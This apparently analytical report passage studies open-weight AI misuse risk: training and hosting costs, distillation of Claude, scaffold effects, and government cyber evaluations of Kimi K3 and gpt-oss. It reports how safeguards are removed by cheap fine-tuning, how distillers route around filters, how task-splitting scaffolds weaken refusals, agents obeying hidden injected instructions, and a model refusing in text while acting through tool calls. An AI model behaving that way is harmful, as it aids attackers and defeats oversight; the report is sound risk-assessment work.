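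Most of the largest open-weight models come from other companies, and most of those are Chinese. Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot acknowledges that the model trails the best closed models overall. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June with no restrictions on use and has since released GLM-5.3. Alibaba and MiniMax also publish many of their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released Large 4, which has a trillion weights. The Rundown AI reported in December that Amazon had released Ergo, which Amazon presents as an American alternative to the Chinese models.

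These companies work with much less money than the American leaders. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch's reckoning. Moonshot's announcement gives no figure for training compute, but a standard rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights that take part in processing each token and D is the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. If it trained on between 10 and 50 trillion tokens (a guess, but a wide one), pretraining took between 0.6 and 3 × 10^25 operations, well below 10^26.

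Less capable models cost even less to train from scratch. The South Korean company SKT trained A.X K2, which has 688 billion weights, as part of a national effort. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the model uses 33 billion weights per token and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. At the prices in the example above, the final training run would cost about $2.3 million. The final run for another Korean model, described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), would cost about half as much. Both developers must have spent considerably more on staff and experiments, and neither model is at the frontier. But the cost rises gradually, from a few million dollars for a capable model to billions for the best one, and how much an actor needs to spend depends on the harm in question.

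### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation lets a developer who is behind the frontier skip some of the work of catching up. A developer sends many tasks to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker "student" model to reproduce them. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the worked examples come from a model. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model requires only API access, although developers of closed models forbid it and try to block it.

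Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of copying its Claude models in this way on a large scale. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which allegedly used them to train three generations of Qwen. It attributes over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, over 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million in 17 days to Z.ai, and over 400,000 in 20 days to Xiaomi. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly set up a reselling service to collect them.

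If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the largest figure, would hold about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as SKT used for all of A.X K2's post-training. That would be very little for pretraining but plenty for teaching an existing model to work as an agent, and Anthropic says agentic tasks and software engineering were among the main targets.

Anthropic competes with all seven companies, benefits if customers and governments distrust them, and holds most of the evidence in its own records. Outside support is limited and weak. Denain and Wu mention a finding by the testing firm Andon Labs that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they add that a model could pick up this habit from AI-written text on the web. The number of exchanges measures traffic and is a poor guide to how much any student model improved. Anthropic says most of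 Z.ai's exchanges were used to clean up material Z.ai had already collected.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. If so, someone testing either company's models through its API could have measured Claude by accident. Tests on downloaded weights would not have this problem.

Distillation weakens the barrier between closed and open models. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a student model gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not inherit Claude's safeguards, so if its developer publishes the weights, anybody can download a model with some of Claude's abilities and use it without Anthropic's monitoring or bans.

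Restricting access seems to help. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which is not open to the public. It also says that Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's public Fable model, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and the best model from a rival American company. One provider's safeguards give only limited protection, because a distiller can choose whichever strong model is least protected.

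### Further training of an open-weight model

An actor with a downloaded model can also train it further. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models for national use, gives figures for its two main models. The larger took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, or 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, and the smaller took 35,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, that is $440,000 and $175,000. Each run used less than a two-hundredth of the compute in the 10^26-operation example.

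The same developers had earlier adjusted the values of another model, Snowdon-1.1-Small, using 49.4 chip-hours, or about $250 at the same price. Changing what a model is willing to do can evidently cost very little, whereas making it more capable costs hundreds or thousands of times as much. An attacker who wants a more compliant model may therefore need only the cheaper kind of training, if the downloaded model is already skilled enough.

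These sums cover only chips. Reinforcement learning for agents also needs people to build tasks and automatic checks, and it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them. Post-training is no longer cheap for the leading companies, and Transformer noted in 2025 that its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. A small group can afford to specialise an open-weight model, but probably can't match a frontier developer's post-training.

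### Hosting Kimi K3

Running K3 is mostly a problem of memory. Moonshot stores most of the weights at 4 bits, or half a byte, so 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1,561 gigabytes. They are larger because some parts of the network stay at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with most of its weights divided among 896 sub-networks, and it sends each token through only 16 of them. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, since the next token may need a different 16.

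A server with eight B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, about 25 too few to hold Kimi K3, according to the cloud company Spheron. Eight of the newer B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 743 for the text the model is working on. An operator using older H100s needs 32 of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, recommends eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X as the easiest arrangement and provides a single command that starts the model.

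Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency, because a company with thousands of customers gets more out of each chip in a large cluster. But one eight-chip server is enough for testing or for a small group running a few agents, as the rental company Runpod confirms.

Hyperstack ran its test deployment for $64 an hour at the "spot" rate, a discounted price for capacity the host can take back at short notice. Running it continuously would cost about $1,500 a day, or $46,000 for 30 days, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company or a successful extortion gang could.

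Most users do not need to rent a server. Moonshot's API charges $15 per million output tokens, $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million repeated input tokens. In the earlier example of an agent that makes a hundred passes and adds 1,000 tokens each time, a session would cost about $2.50 if half of the added text were output and caching worked perfectly. A renter would have to run about 25 such sessions every hour before the $64-an-hour server became cheaper.

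A lone attacker who rents the server anyway is paying mainly for privacy, since Moonshot cannot read the traffic or close the account. For everyone else, an independent host may be cheaper than Moonshot. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured a cost of $0.10 per million tokens, input and output combined, on busy hardware. At that rate the same session costs a host about 50 cents, so the host could charge well below Moonshot's price and still cover that cost.

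### From trainers to users

None of these costs depends on how many companies can train a model like K3, because every user can use the same release. The first company to publish weights at a given level may add thousands of people to n, the number of actors able and willing to build a dangerous agent, but the tenth adds hardly any. Removing one publisher has just as little effect. If Moonshot had not released K3, its users could have used a somewhat weaker model from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

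A list of the organizations that train models is also a poor guide to who intends harm, because an extortion gang that runs K3 on a rented server will not appear in a count of training runs.

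## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Everyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the same weights, but one person's agent may do much more than another's because its scaffold is better. If good scaffolds add a lot of ability, a skilled builder could do serious harm with a mediocre model, and keeping the best models private would protect people less than it seems to.

Researchers can directly measure how much a scaffold adds by running one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. They have done this many times since 2023, and their results range from no difference to a ninefold difference.

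### Scaffolds measured in training compute

An early estimate comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It covers scaffolds along with prompting methods, tools, fine-tuning and anything else that improves a model after its initial training. Gains on different tests come in different units, so Davidson and colleagues convert them all into a "compute-equivalent gain":

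CEG = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. If a model in a scaffold matches a plain model trained with five times the compute, the scaffold's gain is 5.

Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Their main example of an agent scaffold, LATS, has a model assign subtasks to copies of itself, keep a memory and learn from its mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, LATS improved results by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, though it cost about 80 times as much to run. Frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase equals roughly 17 months of growth. Methods that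 needed fine-tuning typically added less than 1% to the cost of the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many more people could extend a frontier model's abilities than could train one, and that developers should leave a safety margin for later improvements when they assess a model's dangers.

The researchers ran no experiments and had to use scores from other papers, so they put little confidence in any single figure. The LATS figure also compares an elaborate scaffold with a prompt containing a few worked examples. Decent scaffolds are now free to download, so a more useful comparison would be between a very good scaffold and an ordinary one.

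### Large gains on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leaderboard, run by a team at Princeton, that tests models and scaffolds in different combinations. The paper reports 21,730 test runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, it compares task-specific scaffolds with a "generalist" scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The task-specific scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons on a coding benchmark and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the results.

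The widest gap was on the coding benchmark, which consists of 50 real problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to low reasoning effort, solved 54% of them in the specialised SWE-Agent scaffold and 6% in the generalist one, according to the leaderboard's page *o4-mini Low (April 2025)*. Each combination had only one run, but chance can't plausibly account for a gap of 24 problems. The leaderboard's table, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists OpenAI's o3 at 46% in SWE-Agent and 0% in the generalist scaffold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 61% and 42%.

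A model that solves 23 problems in one scaffold can clearly program, so the 0% reflects a failure to bring out that ability. This can happen easily. In logs from three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had run into an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Scaffolds can also inflate scores. The team dropped one scaffold from its analysis after discovering that its built-in examples included test questions.

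The other large gain came in December 2025, when Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The team had reported 42% for this model in its scaffold, CORE-Agent. In Claude Code it scored 78%, as the team recounts in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Carlini and the team also found grading errors, and correcting them raised the score to 95%. The official table, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has no corrected score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, so the fair comparison is still 42% against 78%. Other Claude models changed less:

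| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, but only by about four tasks. The team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

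### No significant gain over METR's simple scaffolds

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no improvement. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete in about half of its attempts. It normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe is more elaborate. Before each action, one sub-agent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

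METR compared Claude Code with ReAct on Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant. Earlier trials with other models had shown no major improvement either.

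The comparison may have been a little unfair to the commercial products. Their makers designed them mainly for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, although no user was there to reply. METR thinks better prompts might produce moderate gains. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex. A shortage of tokens probably didn't hold the products back, because quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

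### Why the results disagree

Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but no higher with Claude Code than with ReAct. Although the two comparisons used different tasks, the most likely explanation is that CORE-Agent suited the model badly and ReAct suited it well enough. Replacing a poor scaffold can raise scores a lot, but an elaborate scaffold seems to add little if the existing one is adequate.

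The best evidence for this comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. The study also reran the models with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard coding tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models.

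Chance explains some of the smaller gains in the literature. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. They also cite an experiment in which the scores of ten identical runs differed by as much as 6 points. But variation of that size could not explain a gain from 6% to 54%.

The larger effects depended on which model was paired with which scaffold. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. This was probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit and OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 failed. But on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. In another study cited in the paper, one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to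 73.4% after researchers connected it properly to the benchmark, a gain as large as any on the Princeton leaderboard.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of one scaffold and shows that memory can be a bottleneck too. The plain version keeps the whole conversation in the context window and stops when the window is full. The improved version shortens old tool results as space runs out, intervenes when the model repeats a failing command, and fixes a few predictable command errors. Lewis ran a Qwen model on 169 coding tasks with three window sizes.

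| Context window (tokens) | Solved, plain version | Solved, improved version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The improved scaffold solved two-thirds more tasks than the plain one with the smallest context window, but made no difference with the largest. The plain scaffold solved 59 fewer tasks with the small window than with the largest, and better memory management recovered about half of them. Three other open-weight models also gained between 9 and 31 tasks with the small window. Lewis ran each task only once per version, so the study can't directly measure how much results vary by chance, but the gain on the main model is too large and consistent to dismiss. The improved scaffold would help someone running a model on hardware with little memory, but it didn't take the model beyond what it could do with the plain scaffold and a large enough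 window.

Elaborate scaffolds don't always do better on long tasks. In METR's tests, which included long tasks, ReAct kept up with Claude Code. A simple scaffold has trouble with a long task when the record of the work outgrows the model's context window. The type of task may also matter. Jason Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that mixes web search with reasoning. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for small local models, the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

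Some apparent gains come from extra work that the user pays for. In Lewis's small-window test, the improved version called the model 6,517 times and the plain one 3,280 times, largely because the plain one so often ran out of context and stopped. On the Princeton coding benchmark, o4-mini scored 54% with one scaffold at a cost of $259, and 6% with another at a cost of $87. But extra spending often achieves little. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three scaffolds with two models and found a fortyfold gap in tokens per solved task, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models.

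### Hidden ability and weaker models

A bad scaffold can hide a model's ability. This matters most in tests for dangerous skills, because a tester with an unsuitable scaffold could report a score of 6% for a model that would reach 54% with someone else's scaffold. Testers can reduce that risk by trying several scaffolds and reading the logs of failed attempts.

It is much harder for a good scaffold to lift a weak model above a strong one when the strong model can use the same scaffold. On CORE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code (47%) beat the much newer Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent (42%), but Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code. In Lewis's small-window test, Devstral solved 53 tasks with the improved scaffold, while the main Qwen model solved 43 with the plain scaffold and 72 with the improved one.

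When the models are further apart, the stronger one stays ahead even if its worst run is compared with the weaker one's best. Across all scaffolds, the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 15 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in its best run, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 in its worst. Scaffolds can change the order of models that are close together, and *Mingbird* mentions a study of 66 combinations in which rankings reversed from one scaffold to another. So a better scaffold might make up for a slightly weaker model, but these experiments give little reason to think it can close a large gap. They mostly concern coding, and scaffolds built for security work may add more.

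Stronger models seem to depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6% and 53.6%. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, and more complicated scaffolds did not reliably score higher.

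Part of that narrowing may occur because scores near the top have less room to vary. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the minimal mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold could add at most three points. Liu and Han's harder tasks avoid this problem, since Opus 5 solved only 35 or 36 of the 45. When they removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or replaced Claude Code with a release from a year earlier, the number of tasks solved stayed within one of the normal runs.

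### Models that improve scaffolds

Someone who can't build a good scaffold may be able to have a model build one. In one line of research, agents rewrite their own code. For instance, Live-SWE-agent starts with only a command line and writes new tools as it works. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol change the entire source code of the scaffold it runs in, including the prompts, tools and context handling. The only part it can't change is a small fixed layer that calls the model, executes its commands and records the run.

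When an agent improves its own scaffold, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles by having one model do the tasks throughout while another, the "evolver", edits the first model's scaffold. The scaffold starts as a bare loop with a command line and a way to submit an answer. The evolver reads records of failed attempts, changes the code, receives scores on 160 practice tasks, and repeats. Huang and colleagues then freeze the scaffold and test it on 448 new tasks.

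| Who improved the scaffold | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nobody (starting scaffold) | 29.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3 |
| Human engineers | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 93% of the gap between the starting scaffold and the human-built one. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 closed 78% and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B closed a little over half. The improved scaffolds also helped other models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, so someone could develop a scaffold this way and share it with people who use different models.

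The gains were uneven. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the evolver, scores on search tasks rose from 11.7 to 44.5, and the score on general agent tasks reached 59.4, above the human engineers' 56.3. Scores on office tasks, which need very specific ways of working, rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. The evolvers found most of their improvements early, and some of their later changes did harm. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that respond to better scaffolds, so an ordinary mix of tasks would probably show smaller gains.

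Even so, these results lower the scaffolding threshold. A person without much engineering skill could start from a free scaffold and have an open-weight model adapt it. But the evolvers learned from 160 tasks with reliable scores, and someone building an agent for an unusual purpose would need to find or create a similar set. For a harmful purpose, that could mean setting up realistic targets and recognising a successful attack, which takes some of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

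### Safety training in other people's scaffolds

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation, but they usually test this training in their own setups. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to written questions about safety poorly predict what an agent built on it will do. The agent receives long and messy input, can choose among many more actions, and sees their consequences as it works. They acknowledge that whether the answers carry over is still an open empirical question.

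*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on questions about bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total. Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one with several cooperating agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

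That drop probably looks worse than it is. The map-reduce scaffold often left out the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, and changing a question's format can shift these scores by 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. The differences between models are more worrying for a developer. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test, which no developer could do for every scaffold on the internet.

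The ClawSafety benchmark measures an agent's actions instead of its answers. Wei and colleagues hid harmful instructions in the files, emails and web pages that an agent came across during normal office work, and counted how often it carried them out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 45.8% in Nvidia's NemoClaw and 48.6% in a lightweight scaffold called Nanobot. With 120 cases in the benchmark, these differences could be partly due to chance. The choice of model mattered more, with rates in OpenClaw ranging from 40% to 75% across the five models. But the scaffold also affected which kinds of attack worked. Instructions hidden in emails succeeded against Sonnet 45% of the time in OpenClaw and 62.5% in Nanobot.

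Both studies concern scaffolds whose users mean no harm. There is less evidence on whether a model with tools and a task still refuses users who do mean harm. Gringras cites work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found leading models surprisingly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents. Wei and colleagues cite a study by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a model could refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. A scaffold that splits a job into parts may weaken refusals further, because each call contains less of the context that would reveal the job's purpose. A provider may have to look at the whole series of calls to recognise that purpose.

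## Tests that compare open-weight and closed models as agents

A tester can also swap the model while keeping the tasks, tools and budget the same. This measures how much a builder loses by having only a weaker model. For a builder who relies on downloaded weights, part of that loss is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

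Most of the careful comparisons concern hacking, where a simulated network gives a fairly clear answer about whether an attack worked.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

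AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight require more than ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. The range, named The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

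On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Based on the same results, the newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make its lag five to eight months.

Both models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro finished behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release.

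AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the range doesn't really fit the new figure. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them, and because it cannot tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking skill or just lost track of a long task.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs are useful if the model sometimes succeeds and nobody notices the failures, but they help much less if the model keeps stalling at the same obstacle.

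### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 within a week of Moonshot announcing the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for the stages it reaches.

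| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, whereas the two best closed models did so in six and seven. From that one run, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. The range is easier than most real networks because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that its designers planted.

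A modest difference in reliability per step can produce a big difference in how often a model completes a full run. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with the same probability q, a full run would succeed with probability q^32. A model that completes 10% of its runs would need a q of about 0.93, and a model that completes 65% would need about 0.987. The real steps vary in difficulty, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later ones take longer and require more specialist knowledge. Even so, K3 could be fairly close to the best closed models on a typical step and still far behind them on the whole attack.

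The security company Irregular tested its own copy of K3 and got similar results. According to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on that benchmark at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve scenarios early in 2026. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular thinks K3 is limited more by its reliability over long jobs than by its basic security knowledge. K3 also failed to gain full control in all 41 of its chances on ExploitBench, which suggests that it lacks some difficult skills too.

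### Whether the tests underrate open-weight models

AISI says its July study probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An attacker might spend weeks on prompts and tools for a single model. The K3 assessment was also limited. Because of how K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

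Token limits and simple scaffolds also lower scores, for closed models as well as open-weight ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable over time but understates what all of them can do. On the ranges, AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Better scaffolds might also raise scores. If extra tokens and better scaffolds help every model about equally, the lag stays roughly the same, but the scores understate the absolute danger.

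A bigger problem for anyone worried about misuse is that UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but members of the public who pay for API access get the version with safeguards, while someone running an open-weight model can use nearly all of its capabilities. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone the closed providers reliably block, the best open-weight model is the best model available, so its lag behind closed models is irrelevant.

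The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 does so much worse on hacking than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accuses Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain plenty of programming but few sophisticated attacks, and a model trained on them might not learn to carry out such attacks.

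This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on K3, and there is some evidence against it. In Anthropic's distillation experiments, student models gained hacking ability even from exchanges that had little to do with hacking. The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but Moonshot chose and published those 35 itself. American developers may also have trained their models harder on security work.

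### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

An attacker can train an open-weight model further, which ordinary tests don't attempt. OpenAI tested this in August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for chips, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate that attacker, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further with its own reinforcement learning system.

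A short stage of training that rewarded compliance was enough to bring refusals close to zero, and it did little harm to the model's other abilities.

Making the model a better hacker was much harder. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 security puzzles and gave it a terminal and a web browser. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below that of o3, OpenAI's closed model. They also tried having the model imitate successful attempts, and using a scaffold that generated several possible actions at each step for the model to choose from. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many tries on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live network that somebody is monitoring.

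Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints on OpenAI's five simulated networks. Most failures came from the agent wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, ignoring hints or giving up on promising ideas too early, and had little to do with security. Extra training on security puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

Eleven months later, K3 completed a 32-step range without any special training by the testers. The two studies used different ranges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better general training by frontier developers improved open-weight models' hacking ability more than a well-funded specialist could. The gpt-oss study has gaps. Its scaffolds were simple, its training data contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release.

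Wallace and colleagues also raise a problem with their own standard. They judged the release partly by how much it added to what other open-weight models could already do, and found that it added little. If every developer applies that test, successive releases can each add a little and together make a dangerous capability available to everyone.

### Evidence on biology

The gpt-oss study is also one of the few direct comparisons of open-weight and closed models on dangerous biology. After further training, gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had not given the rival open-weight models the same training, so their worst-case scores would be higher.

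Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss never refused the security tasks and seldom found anything useful online. The scaffold's tools may therefore matter more in biology than in hacking, since much of the difficulty in biology is finding and combining published knowledge.

Beyond that study, there is little evidence. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that frontier models beat PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%, and that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But it did not report biology results for open-weight and closed models separately. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares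 agents with PhD biologists. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that required creativity. These comparisons are between AI and people, so they don't show how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones either.

Tests of whether agents can choose and run specialised biology software are rarer still, and RAND, an American research institute, notes that few exist. Much of this software is itself open-weight AI, trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for protein models, though further training may undo the protection. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that this retraining used to require experience in computational biology, and that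 coding agents are lowering the requirement.

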